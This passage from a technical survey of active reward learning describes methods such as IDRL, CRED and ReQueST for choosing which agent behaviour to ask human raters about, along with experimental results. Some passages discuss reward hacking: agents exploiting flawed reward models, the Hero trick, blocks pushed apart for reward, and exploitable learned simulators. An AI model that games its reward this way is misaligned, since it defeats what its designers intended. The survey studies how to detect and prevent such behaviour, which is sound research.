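IDRL's first questions were about clips near the start of the corridor, where the early policies kept the agent. As later policies took the agent further, the questions moved along the corridor too. The other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor. IDRL's reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall, but it was accurate in the parts of the corridor that the agent reached.

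The corridor suits this approach particularly well. In a driving task, IDRL was only slightly better than information gain about the reward. On eight standard simulated-robot tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, it learned faster on average but did worse than random selection on a few. It also took about 40 hours on the corridor tasks, where the other methods took two or three. In all these experiments a program gave the answers, so they did not test whether people would find the questions easy. Lindner and colleagues also tried volume removal and found that it often got stuck.

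Other work besides *Information Directed Reward Learning* has also looked beyond the reward's parameters. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites earlier work that found scores based on uncertainty about the parameters to be suboptimal and proposed a score based on regret instead. But ignoring whatever does not affect the current choice can leave a robot unprepared for later ones. If the robot never asks about the pear, it will not know what to do in a kitchen where the pear is within reach. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward for use in other environments.

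### The trajectory that looks best

A much simpler rule is to ask about the *estimated-optimal trajectory*, the one with the highest reward under the learner's current estimate. The agent would follow this trajectory if training stopped now, so a correction is likely to change its behaviour.

The estimate for this trajectory is usually too high, even if the estimates in general are unbiased. Suppose there are 100 options, all with a true value of 0, and the learner's estimates have independent errors that follow a standard normal distribution. The average estimate is 0, but the option with the highest estimate is the one with the largest positive error, which is about 2.5 on average. This error grows with the number of options, from about 1.5 for 10 options to 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000.

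Equal true values are an extreme case. If the true values of the 100 options vary as much as the errors do, the highest estimate averages about 3.5, and the true value of that option averages about 1.8. The option is better than most of the others, but half of its apparent lead is error.

The top option is therefore a good one to ask about, because its estimate is probably wrong and the agent is about to act on it. If a rater corrects the estimate from 2.5 to 0, the runner-up takes its place, with an estimate that is about 2.1 too high. If the errors were independent, the learner would have to correct the options one by one. But a reward model's errors are usually related. If the model overrates shots that look as if they will hit but miss, as in the Atari game Hero, a few low ratings for such shots can lower the estimates for every trajectory that contains one.

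An agent that has trained for long enough on its reward model produces roughly the estimated-optimal trajectory, so on-policy feedback will eventually cover it. To ask people about that trajectory before the agent produces it, the program needs a way to predict what the agent would do, such as a simulator and a planner.

Like on-policy feedback, the rule rarely corrects underestimates, because an option that the learner underrates will not reach the top of the list. El Hasnaouy and colleagues apply the rule by generating the trajectory that is best under the current estimate and comparing it with one from an earlier or random controller. After 20 initial labelled pairs and 20 of these queries, their controller was about as good as one trained on 300 pairs, and a programmed rater preferred it from 98 of 200 starting states. But they warn that the method can get stuck on one solution because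 it does not reward exploration of different behaviour.

Researchers have found several ways to keep the benefits of asking about the estimated optimum while also asking about other trajectories. One is to rank a trajectory higher if its reward might exceed the current estimate. Another is to ask about the trajectories that would be optimal under each of several different rewards, instead of under one average. ReQueST, the method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, uses four acquisition functions, only one of which favours high predicted reward.

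### Two approaches from 2012

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had swarms of robots in mind. An expert can say whether a swarm behaves well but can hardly demonstrate the behaviour or write a reward for each robot. In their method, the agent shows one new trajectory at a time, and the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. The agent picks the new trajectory by its *expected utility of selection*:

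$$\text{EUS}(\text{new}) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\max\big(R(\text{new}),\, R(\text{best so far})\big)\big]$$

The formula takes the maximum because the expert will keep whichever of the two is better. In the earlier delivery robot example, it gives 7 for the untried route C, which could be worth 9 or −10, and 5 for showing the familiar route A again. A route certain to be worth 6 would score 6. So the robot asks about C, even though taking it would be a bad bet. The formula counts the good outcomes of uncertain trajectories and ignores the bad ones, which is right for choosing a question but would be reckless if the robot chose its actions that way.

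Akrour and colleagues tested an approximation of this score on two simulated problems. In one, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In the other, the agent chooses monthly drug doses for a cancer patient, and a programmed expert prefers the treatment that ends with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity. On both problems, about 15 rankings were enough to match inverse reinforcement learning, which started with an expert demonstration. However, the agent in *APRIL* carries out each trajectory before the expert ranks it. That is fine for a simulated patient, but with a real one, the expert would have to be asked before the treatment was given.

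Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli compared candidates for the expert's ideal policy in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Their program keeps a probability distribution over policies, without inferring a reward function. For each query, it draws a starting state, draws two policies from this distribution, and runs both in a simulator briefly, often for just ten steps. If the two trajectories differ enough, the expert says which is better. They call this method query by disagreement. A slower variant generates many such pairs and picks the one whose answer should change the distribution most.

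Queries can start from states that the agent would not reach by itself, so they can cover situations outside its experience. But some states make poor starting points. In a bicycle-balancing task, most randomly chosen states lead to a fall whatever the rider does, so the trajectories from them reveal little about which policy is better. Wilson and colleagues therefore started only from states close to balanced.

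The benefit of active selection varied a lot between tasks. On the car-and-hill problem, 50 queries from the slower variant did as well as more than 500 random ones. Many different policies for that problem behave almost identically, so the two trajectories in a random pair were often impossible to tell apart. On the bicycle and swinging-robot tasks, active selection helped only a little because random pairs were already informative. The expert was again a program that knew the ideal policy.

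### Asking about second-best behaviour

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) starts from the way engineers write reward functions. A designer tries one, watches what the agent does and adjusts the function until the behaviour looks right. The final function indicates which behaviour is best in the training environment and little else.

Their example is a program that buys flights for a customer named Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a night flight. Alice adjusts the weights for price and stops until the program picks the right flight in training, a $7 non-stop one. The program never wrongly picks a night flight in training, so Alice forgets to penalise night flights, and the program later buys one. The new method would instead have asked Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One would lead the program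 to buy a $6 night flight, and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but by choosing the $8 one, Alice shows that she would pay to avoid a night flight.

A learner can get much more information from comparisons that include second-best behaviour than from learning only which behaviour is best. With five possible reward functions, identifying the best one gives at most 2.3 bits, while ranking all five, which has 120 possible results, gives up to 6.9 bits. The program uses information gain to choose which reward functions to show the designer, who can compare them by the behaviour each one produces. The program does not need to search the space of trajectories, which is usually much larger than the space of rewards.

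Mindermann and colleagues tested simulated designers on flight shopping and a navigation task, training on one environment and testing on 100 others. After as few as five queries, having the designer choose from small random sets of reward functions led to better results in the new environments than offering all the functions at once. Large sets were better at the start, when the learner still had to find roughly the right behaviour. Choosing the sets actively worked better than choosing them at random. In another version, the designer adjusts one or a few weights while the program holds the others fixed, so the designer only has to consider the effects of those features.

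The method cannot learn about a feature that does not occur in the training environment. If none of the available flights leaves at night, Alice's choices between reward functions will not reveal what she thinks of night flights. Mindermann and colleagues suggested that the program could also design environments.

### Asking what would be best, in an environment made for the question

CRED does this. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, presented an early version for delivery robots, and *CRED* extends it to other tasks and to human raters. For a given environment, the program works as follows:

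1. It draws many possible sets of reward weights from its belief and keeps a few that differ strongly from one another.
2. For each of these, it asks what would be best if this were the true reward, and computes that trajectory.
3. It calculates the information gain for every pair of the resulting trajectories and keeps the best pair.

An outer search then changes the environment, for example by turning a grass path into gravel, and repeats the three steps. It chooses each new environment using a statistical model fitted to the scores so far. The rater sees the most informative pair from the most informative environment.

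To see why the environment matters, suppose the grass route is both shorter and flatter than the pavement. A customer who wants speed and one who dislikes hills will both choose it. If the program puts a hill on the grass route, they will choose differently, and one answer can tell them apart.

Tung and colleagues tested the early version with ten simulated users. The method converged within 15 queries, compared with about 25 for the next best method, which generated random trajectories and used information gain to select pairs from them. On grid maps not used in training, its policies earned on average 0.7% less than the best possible reward, compared with 4.4% less for the random-trajectory method.

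The parts of the method worked much less well separately. Without the changes to the environment, trajectories that were optimal under sampled rewards led to a loss of 4.5% on the grid maps, no better than random trajectories. On street maps they led to a loss of 1.7%, compared with 0.3% for random trajectories and 0.01% for the full method. The random trajectories had an advantage because they did not have to reach the destination, so they could show more varied combinations of features. The case for asking about trajectories that are optimal under sampled rewards is therefore weaker when the environment stays fixed.

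The 2026 experiments add two tasks, landing a spacecraft and carrying coffee across a cluttered table. They also compare CRED with a baseline based on on-policy feedback, in which the agent follows the policy that is best under its average belief but takes a random action a quarter of the time. The baseline's learned reward levelled off at around 60% accuracy, and after about eight queries it found hardly any informative questions. CRED reached 91% to 99.8% accuracy, depending on the task.

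These raters are simulated too, but *CRED* also reports a study with 25 people recruited on a university campus. They answered six queries for each of two tasks, one with the coffee robot and one with a delivery robot. The trajectories were simulated and shown as arrows drawn over the scene, so no robot had to carry them out first. In the table, "random" means random trajectories in randomly varied environments, "average belief" means the on-policy baseline, and all figures are medians.

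| Measure | CRED | Random | Average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true reward, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the true reward, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7, higher is easier) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The difference between CRED and the random method on the coffee task was not statistically significant. The researchers also told participants to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, rather than asking for their own preferences, so that there would be a true reward to compare with. The study therefore shows that people could apply a given preference to imagined scenes, and that CRED's questions made this easier.

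In simulation, the random method was competitive with CRED on the delivery task, but people found its questions the hardest to answer. A simulated rater computes the return of an aimless trajectory as easily as that of a sensible one, whereas a person has to work out what the robot is doing. Mindermann and colleagues predicted in 2018 that trajectories that are optimal for some reward would be easier to understand than random ones, and the ease ratings fit that prediction.

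CRED needs a lot of computation because it has to plan several trajectories for every environment it considers. It also needs a simulator in which it can change the terrain and predict what the robot would then do. Sadigh and colleagues likewise relied on known car dynamics, and Wilson and colleagues on a simulator that can start from any state. Many tasks have no such simulator, so the learner has to build a dynamics model from recorded experience before it can generate trajectories to ask about.

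## Generating hypothetical trajectories: the ReQueST method

ReQueST (short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation") is a method for learners that start without a simulator. It learns a rough simulator from recordings and uses it to compose *hypothetical trajectories*, which a rater judges although nobody has carried them out. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues described the method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, which they released in December 2019 and published at a machine learning conference in July 2020. The trolley example above comes from that paper.

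At the start, the agent has no information about how the environment responds, what the user wants or which states are unsafe. The user can answer questions about rewards and unsafe states, but the user's time is valuable. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives two examples of unsafe behaviour: driving a mobile robot into a ditch and sending an embarrassing email to one's boss.

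### From recordings to a deployed agent

The method has five steps, and the middle three repeat:

1. **Learn to imagine the environment.** The program fits two models to recorded behaviour: one of the states in which episodes start, and a *dynamics model*, which predicts what state follows from a given state and action. The recordings need no rewards. They can come from an agent that acts at random or from a careful expert.
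2. **Compose a query.** The program searches for a trajectory that would be informative to ask about and not too implausible.
3. **Ask for labels.** The rater labels every step of the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. **Refit the reward models.** The program trains several neural networks on all the labels so far and returns to step 2 with the new networks.
5. **Deploy a planning agent.** Once the user is satisfied with the predicted rewards, the agent starts to act. It uses the dynamics model to predict where different actions would lead, takes the first action of the best plan, and then plans again.

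No agent acts in the environment during steps 2 to 4. The agent in step 5 doesn't need to learn by trial and error, because it can use its dynamics model to predict the consequences of an action before taking it.

In a video game, each state is an image with thousands of pixels, which would make the search in step 2 very slow. The program therefore learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and to turn such a list back into an image. It generates hypothetical trajectories in the compressed form, then converts them into clips for the rater.

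Step 3 uses labels rather than the comparisons used in most of the work described so far. Each network predicts how likely a step is to be good, neutral or unsafe, and the program converts these probabilities into a reward using a fixed value for each label. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) re-ran the method on a racing game with values of 10 for good, 0 for neutral and −1 for unsafe. With these values, a step that is 70% likely to be good, 20% neutral and 10% unsafe has a predicted reward of 7 + 0 − 0.1 = 6.9.

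These values need to be chosen carefully. With the same numbers, a step that is 20% likely to be good and 80% likely to be unsafe scores 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, higher than a step that is certain to be neutral. That is reasonable if "unsafe" means putting a wheel on the grass, but if it means driving into a ditch, the penalty has to be much larger, and the labels don't determine how large.

### The price of an implausible question

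In step 2, the program looks for the trajectory τ that solves

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau} \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

J is an acquisition function, and p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory according to the two models from step 1. The constant λ, which is zero or more, sets how much realism counts. The second term breaks down into

$$\log p(\tau) = \log P_{\text{start}} + \sum_{\text{steps}} \log P_{\text{dynamics}}$$

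These are two of the three factors in the probability of a trajectory given earlier. The third, the probability that the policy picks each action, is missing. A thermostat query in which the heater stays on at 75°F therefore gets no extra penalty, even if no policy so far would have left it on, but a query in which the room jumps from 65 to 90°F in one step gets a large penalty.

Suppose the program has two candidate queries for the delivery robot, with made-up scores. In the first, the robot drives along a familiar pavement, and the query has an acquisition score of 0.1 and a log-probability of −2. In the second, the robot suddenly appears at the edge of a pond, and the query has an acquisition score of 1 and a log-probability of −20.

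| λ | Total for the pavement | Total for the pond | Query shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | Pond |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.80 | Pond |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 0.1 | −0.10 | −1.00 | Pavement |

The program adjusts a trajectory instead of picking one from a list like this. It starts with some trajectory and repeatedly changes the states and actions a little in the direction that raises the total fastest. It can do this because the reward models and the dynamics model are differentiable. Since it adjusts the states as well as the actions, it can also break the dynamics for a penalty, for example by letting the robot begin a step somewhere other than where the last one ended.

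### Four kinds of question

Finding the query that would improve the agent most is intractable, for much the same reasons as in the previous section, so Reddy and colleagues used four simple substitutes for J. The table's examples describe clips that the program generated for a racing game after training, with λ set to favour realism.

| The program looks for | Purpose | Car Racing clip |
|---|---|---|
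| The most uncertain reward | Get labels where the networks disagree | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
| The highest predicted reward | Expose reward hacking | The car follows the road around a bend |
| The lowest predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe states | The car leaves the road as fast as it can |
| The greatest novelty | Cover states unlike those already labelled | The car stays still |

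**Uncertainty** is ensemble disagreement. For each step, the program measures how far each network's prediction is from the average prediction of all m networks:

$$J_{\text{uncertain}}(\tau) = \sum_{\text{steps}} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p}\big)$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If one network assigns a step a 90% chance of being unsafe and another assigns it 10%, the average is 50% and the score is 0.53 bits. If both assign 50%, the score is 0. The information gain for a customer who answers correctly 90% of the time is also 0.53 bits, because the two formulas are equivalent if each network counts as one equally likely hypothesis about how the rater will answer.

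Optimising for **high predicted reward** produces the estimated-optimal trajectory. Rating this trajectory serves the same purpose as on-policy feedback in the Atari experiments, but the rater sees a way of exploiting the reward model before any agent has used it.

**Low predicted reward** is the same score with the sign reversed. Its stated purpose is to put unsafe states into the training data, but it also helps correct underestimates, which on-policy feedback and questions about the estimated optimum rarely do. If the networks wrongly give a route the worst score on the map, this query selects that route for rating. It will miss routes that the networks underrate only moderately.

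**Novelty** increases with a trajectory's distance from those the rater has already labelled. It doesn't depend on the networks' predictions, which is useful because the networks all learn from the same labels and can therefore agree with one another and still be wrong.

### Recognising digits

The first of the three experiments tested only the choice of queries, without sequences of actions. Each state was an image of a handwritten digit, which the agent had to identify. The training and test environments contained different digits, so a learner limited to queries about training images would have no labels for the test digits, while ReQueST could generate images of them.

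ReQueST did better on the test digits, but it had an advantage because Reddy and colleagues had trained its image generator on pictures of all ten digits. The training data excluded the test images but included many other examples of every digit in the test. The result therefore supports only the claim that a program that already has a good model of unfamiliar situations can use that model to produce questions about them. It does not show that the program could have generated the test digits after training only on the others.

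The labels in the 2020 digit experiment came from a program, and composed queries had once failed badly when people labelled digits. *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (2015) adds some detail about that failure, a 1992 experiment by Lang and Baum. They expected people to make errors if they labelled the composed images one at a time, so they let each person scan through a range of images with a mouse and click on the one at the very edge of recognisability. The resulting classifier was still worse than a simple baseline that used no such judgements, and Lang and Baum concluded that people cannot find this boundary. A simulated rater has no trouble with such images, so the 2020 result does not show that the problem with human raters has been solved.

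### Finding the trap without falling in

The navigation experiment demonstrates the method most clearly. The map is a square with a goal region and a trap. In training, the agent starts in the lower left corner, at (0, 0), and can reach the goal without going near the trap. In the test, it starts in the upper right corner, at (1, 1), and has to go around the trap to reach the goal.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with learners trained on labels for real trajectories from the training environment. One baseline used trajectories from an agent that moved at random. Another, adapted from earlier work on human feedback, used an agent that pursued the highest reward under the current reward model. That agent found the goal right away and had no incentive to explore further, so its reward model never received labels on the trap.

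| Result in the test environment | ReQueST | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe states recognised | All | None |
| Runs in which the agent entered the trap | None | 75% |
| Runs in which the agent reached the goal | About 60–80% | About 0% |

The first two rows describe the reward model and the agent at the end of training. With few labels, ReQueST's agent also ended up in the trap in about 90% of runs, and that share fell towards zero as the number of labels grew. The last row is an approximate reading of Leike and Reddy's published learning curves.

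A reward model that marked the entire map as unsafe would also classify every unsafe state correctly. The last row rules this out, since an agent with such a model would have no reason to prefer the goal. But the successful method's agent reached neither the goal nor the trap in about a quarter of runs, so it was much better at avoiding the trap than at completing the task.

Early on, the networks extrapolated from only a few labels and predicted high rewards in a region outside the goal. The queries for high predicted reward therefore went to this region. After the rater labelled those steps correctly, the networks' predictions there fell, and later queries for high reward moved to the true goal. Meanwhile, the queries for low reward and for uncertainty collected labels in and around the trap. By the end, the predicted rewards closely matched the boundaries of the goal and the trap. The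 baselines' reward models made the goal region too large and did not capture the trap.

An agent deployed with the early reward model would have gone to the false region and stayed there. On-policy feedback would then have corrected the error, as it did in the Atari games. ReQueST corrected the error before deployment, which is its main claimed advantage over ordinary feedback.

Reddy and colleagues, however, wrote the navigation dynamics into the program by hand, so the agent could simulate movement correctly everywhere on the map, including inside the trap. Each query was also only one step long. The experiment shows that people, or a program in their place, could teach an agent about a trap it has never visited if the agent can already simulate moving there, but it doesn't test whether the agent could learn to simulate this.

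### Car Racing

In Car Racing, the agent sees the track from above and controls the steering, the accelerator and the brake. It should cover as many new patches of road as possible and stay off the grass. The states are images, and here the program did have to learn the dynamics from recordings. As in navigation, testing started from different states than training.

ReQueST's agent collected a reward of nearly 1,700 at its best, while the baselines stayed below 1,000. The game is a harder test than navigation because the imagined clips contained errors, and the agent also had to plan with the faulty model that produced them. But it is still simple, with a single car on an empty track. Leike and Reddy said they had shown the method only in simulated domains with relatively simple dynamics, and suggested trying it in 3D environments with other agents.

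### How realistic the questions should be

Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiments with different values of λ, and the best value depended on the task. Implausible queries were essential in navigation, but the learner did best with plausible ones in Car Racing.

The navigation result makes sense given the task setup. Training episodes usually begin in the lower left corner and a query is one step long, so a query that must start there cannot reach a trap on the other side of the map. With a low λ, the program can place the agent next to the trap without a path leading there. In the terms used earlier, this behaviour is reachable only from a different starting point, and the test then started the agent from that point. The start of such a query is implausible, but the step itself obeys the dynamics, so the label is valid.

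When Reddy and colleagues tuned the Car Racing queries to be informative rather than realistic, three of the four kinds of clip became more extreme but otherwise looked much the same. The novelty clips, however, changed from showing a car standing still to showing a car heading for the white void beyond the edge of the map. This implausible scene is new to the reward model, but no drive along the track leads to it, so a label for it is of little use.

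A single term in the objective penalises unusual starts and impossible steps in the same way, although the learner may need feedback on unusual starts before it moves to a new environment. A designer could weight the two parts separately, with a low weight for the start and a high one for the dynamics. For navigation, this would presumably have kept the useful queries and excluded the nonsensical ones.

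λ is hard to tune in practice. Reddy and colleagues could try many values because their raters were programs and they could measure the true reward at the end. Someone using the method on a real robot has neither advantage and would have to guess how far the important situations lie from the recordings.

The researchers also removed some of the acquisition functions to find out which ones mattered. No single function was always the most useful, and the value of each varied with the task and the amount of data the learner had already collected. This is plausible because querying for high predicted reward can hardly reveal reward hacking before the networks have learned to associate anything with a high reward. Using all four protects against relying on the wrong one. If labels are split equally and one function turns out to be useless for the task, a quarter of the rater's work is wasted.

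### When training and deployment match

ReQueST's advantage over the baselines depended on a change of environment between training and test. When Reddy and colleagues tested the reward models in the environment where the baselines had collected their trajectories, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes did worse.

This is a reason to doubt that the results show a general gain in efficiency. The page for the released code, *ReQueST*, lists better query efficiency among the method's benefits, but this seems true only when the agent will face situations that its own behaviour in training would not have produced. Otherwise, labels for those situations take as much effort to collect as any others and do little to improve its performance.

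*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as a common problem. It argues that selecting queries by ensemble disagreement often picks behaviour that the current policy is unlikely to produce, so the answers do little for the agent's learning. It proposes asking about behaviour close to what the policy currently does, which is nearly the opposite of what ReQueST does.

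Both recommendations can be right. Suppose a learner has 1,000 labels and uses half of them on states the agent will never visit. If the error in the predicted reward falls inversely with the square root of the number of labels, as it does for a simple average, the error on the states the agent does visit is about 41% higher than if all the labels had been used there. That may be acceptable if it
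 reveals a trap that would otherwise catch the agent three times out of four. But there is no benefit if there is no trap, or if the agent will never go near it. The learner's training data can't be used to determine which case applies, so the designer has to judge how much deployment will differ from training.

### The simulated raters

Programs supplied all the labels in these experiments. This matters more here than in many other experiments on reward learning, because the method depends on getting good answers about strange trajectories. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues later tested the method with people in *Avoiding Unsafe States in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*.

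For navigation, the simulated rater could check whether a point lay inside the trap, so its answer was correct however odd the query. Car Racing's scoring rule applies only to the real game, so it could not be used to rate images generated by a learned model. According to Kazantzidis and colleagues, the original experiments instead used a separate reward model as the rater, trained on many expert and random drives.

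Such a rater may be unreliable on images unlike any real drive. Realistic queries may have worked best in Car Racing because the implausible clips were uninformative, or because the rater labelled them badly. The sweep over λ cannot separate these explanations. A person might have done better or worse than the program on the same clips. For example, a person can decline to judge a nonsensical image, whereas the network always outputs one of its three labels.

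In each experiment, Reddy and colleagues also did every training run only three times, with different random choices (seeds) each time. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of one would still beat all three runs of the other 10% of the time. The trap result is fairly convincing even with three runs, because the design of the task explains why one method always recognised the trap and the others never did. Three runs are weak evidence for smaller differences, such as those between neighbouring values of λ or between subsets of the acquisition functions.

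### Somebody has to record the ditch

Reddy and colleagues describe ReQueST as a way to learn about unsafe states without visiting them. Rohin Shah disputed this in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He saw a problem with both sources of the recordings that the dynamics model learns from. An agent that acts at random will certainly enter unsafe states, so the damage happens during data collection instead of later. If the recordings show only safe behaviour by experts, the model will assign probability only to safe behaviour, and ReQueST will not generate unsafe trajectories for anyone to label. The resulting agent either keeps to what the experts did or eventually enters an unsafe state that its reward model does not recognise.

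The experiments do not resolve this objection, because the recordings came from a random policy and the programmers supplied the dynamics in navigation. A low λ lets the program go beyond safe recordings, but if the dynamics model was never trained on a car leaving the road, there is no reason to expect a realistic picture of what happens next.

There are still good reasons to separate the recordings from the agent's training. People can stage failures harmlessly. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest a vehicle that stops gently against foam barriers, or a robot that drops plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. For a cliff, they would record the car near the edge and have raters label that unsafe. Archives of past accidents may already exist. Because the way a car moves does not depend on what its owner wants, the same recordings can also serve many users.

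The number of unsafe states also matters, even if it cannot be zero. In the 2026 experiments, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent with access to the true reward spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass or kerb while it learned Car Racing. The learned simulator was trained on recordings of 600 games played by people, who mostly drove safely and sometimes made deliberate mistakes. Another method that, like ReQueST, plans with a learned simulator performed only moderately worse with 25 recordings, but its performance collapsed with 10. A learner may therefore need relatively few recordings, at least in a game this simple, but some of them have to show things going wrong.

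### Mistakes in the imagined world

In ReQueST, labels correct the reward model but not the dynamics model, which the method uses both to generate queries and to plan the deployed agent's actions. If the dynamics model is wrong, the agent can behave badly even when every label is accurate.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze in which a faulty dynamics model lets the agent pass through a wall. One imagined route goes through the wall and reaches the exit in three steps, while another goes around it and takes seven. A rater asked which route is better at the task may well choose the short one, and the agent will then plan to walk into the wall. ReQueST's labels for individual steps have the same weakness, because a rater can correctly label the step that ends at the exit as good even though the agent can't actually get there through the wall.

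The query for high predicted reward makes this more likely, because it searches for the trajectory that scores highest under the two learned models together. That trajectory may score highly because of an error in the dynamics model as easily as one in the reward model. The realism term does not prevent this if the dynamics model assigns the impossible step a high probability.

This is a general problem with learned simulators. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if one policy ranks above another in the model but below it in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large enough. It also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while avoiding a relaxed version of the problem. This favours short plans and frequent replanning from the real state, which ReQueST's agent already uses.

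Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose instead asking people which of two imagined trajectories is more physically realistic. People are good at noticing when an object passes through a wall, and they don't need to know the task. Their answers train the dynamics model itself. In simulated mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted steps from 87.6% to 97.2% when the program chose the steps it was least certain of, and to 93.2% when it chose steps evenly. But learning dynamics from scratch this way is slow, and it took about a million comparisons to match what a model could learn from 1,000 observed steps. A program gave the answers here as well, so these experiments don't test the assumption that people would spot the errors.

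The simplest precaution for ReQueST would be to add a fourth label for steps that could not happen. The program could then leave those steps out of the reward data and treat them as a sign that its dynamics model needs more recordings.

### The cost of composing a question

The 2020 experiments used a simulated rater, so they did not measure how long a person would have to wait for queries. Kazantzidis and colleagues measured this when they re-ran ReQueST on Car Racing with a real user. On their hardware, the program took about 3 minutes and 14 seconds to generate one 50-step query. Their best model used 75 queries, which meant about 242 minutes of waiting. The user also spent 102 minutes giving 3,675 labels, at an average of 1.66 seconds each, which brought the total to almost six hours.

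The waiting is hard to avoid because each query depends on the previous answers. The program could prepare several queries at once, but the later ones would be based on an outdated reward model. Faster computers shorten the wait, but longer trajectories and more complicated robots need a longer search.

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, reduced both kinds of work. They criticised ReQueST for requiring a label on every state, and had people compare whole trajectories instead. For the queries, they reused trajectories that the agent had already imagined while planning. Their planner draws many sequences of actions, predicts the result of each, keeps the best ones and draws new sequences similar to those, then repeats the process several times. The early sequences vary a lot and the late ones are close to the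 estimated optimum, which gives the program a varied pool of trajectories from which to select pairs by information gain. Because the agent has to plan anyway, generating the queries takes almost no extra computation. However, the method is less safe than ReQueST, because the agent acts in the real environment while its reward model is still unfinished.

Kazantzidis and colleagues dropped the search. Instead, a person drove in the learned simulator for ten episodes of about 30 seconds each, sometimes leaving the road on purpose, and then labelled clips from these drives. The driving took five minutes, compared with 242 for the search. The clips from the drives scored 25.6 on a measure of variety, and ReQueST's scored 14.4. The resulting agent also collected more reward than ReQueST's, but with ten test runs per method the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The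 two agents did not differ measurably in how often they drove on the grass.

The comparison involved one user and one game, in which any driver can guess what might go wrong. A person will try the mistakes they can think of. The trick with the spiders in Hero was not one people would think of, and a search for the highest predicted reward is more likely to find such a trick than someone driving around for five minutes. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest combining the two by first labelling a person's drives, then running one or a few rounds of ReQueST's search to cover what the person missed.

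## Imagined trajectories rated by people

ReQueST's first experiments used programs as raters, in simple two-dimensional worlds. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) then tested the method with people in a 3D game. Contractors recorded the behaviour used to train the dynamics model and rated the clips it generated.

### Apples, a cliff and two red blocks

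The agent walks around an arena, which it sees in first person through 96 by 72 pixel images. It eats an apple by getting close to it. Two apples are in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. An episode lasts up to 900 steps, or about 15 seconds.

The game has two versions with different dangers. In the cliff-edge version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off. In the dangerous-blocks version, the arena has two red blocks, and the distance between them determines an ordinary learner's reward, so an agent can raise its reward by pushing the blocks apart without eating anything. Any contact with a block counts as unsafe. Each version comes in three arena sizes, and the danger is easier to avoid in the larger ones.

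### Drawing a reward

Raters gave their feedback as *reward sketches*, a technique that Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, trace to work by Cabi and colleagues. The rater draws a curve under a clip with the mouse, and the height of the curve at each moment is the reward for that frame. The instructions fixed the heights:

| What the clip shows | Height |
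|---|---|
| No apple in view | 0 |
| An apple far away | 2.5 |
| An apple close by | 5 |
| An apple closer still | 7.5 |
| An apple very close | 10 |
| The agent too close to the edge or a red block | −10 |

The instructions gave danger precedence over apples. They also ruled out curve heights between 0 and −10, so the curve had to rate the agent as either safe or unsafe. The program then rescaled the curve to run from −1 to 1. Each clip was 50 steps long, so one sketch could provide 50 numbers, whereas a comparison of two clips provides one answer.

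People rated clips in two rounds. In the first, the dynamics model generated 500 clips from random action sequences, and the program trained a reward model on the sketches. In the second, the program searched for action sequences with an especially high or low predicted reward and produced 100 clips of each kind. The search changed only the actions, while the original ReQueST could also change the states. Every clip therefore started from a recorded scene and followed the learned dynamics, and nobody had to tune λ, the weight on realism.

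| Human work | Amount | People | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the game safely | 15,000 trajectories | 20 | 160 |
| First round of rating | 500 sketches | 1 | 8 |
| Second round of rating | 200 sketches | 1 | 2 |

The recordings took 16 times as long as the ratings. They had to cover the whole game, so contractors had instructions to look at everything from many angles and to eat apples only sometimes. The work was dull, and some contractors spent part of it idle or walking in a straight line. The agent may not have needed all the ratings, since its performance levelled off after about 250 sketches.

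### Fewer falls, fewer apples

In the cliff-edge game, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than training a standard reinforcement learning agent. The standard agent learned from the true reward and eventually ate all three apples, but it first fell off the edge more than 900 times, even in the best case. ReQueST's agent ate two apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes.

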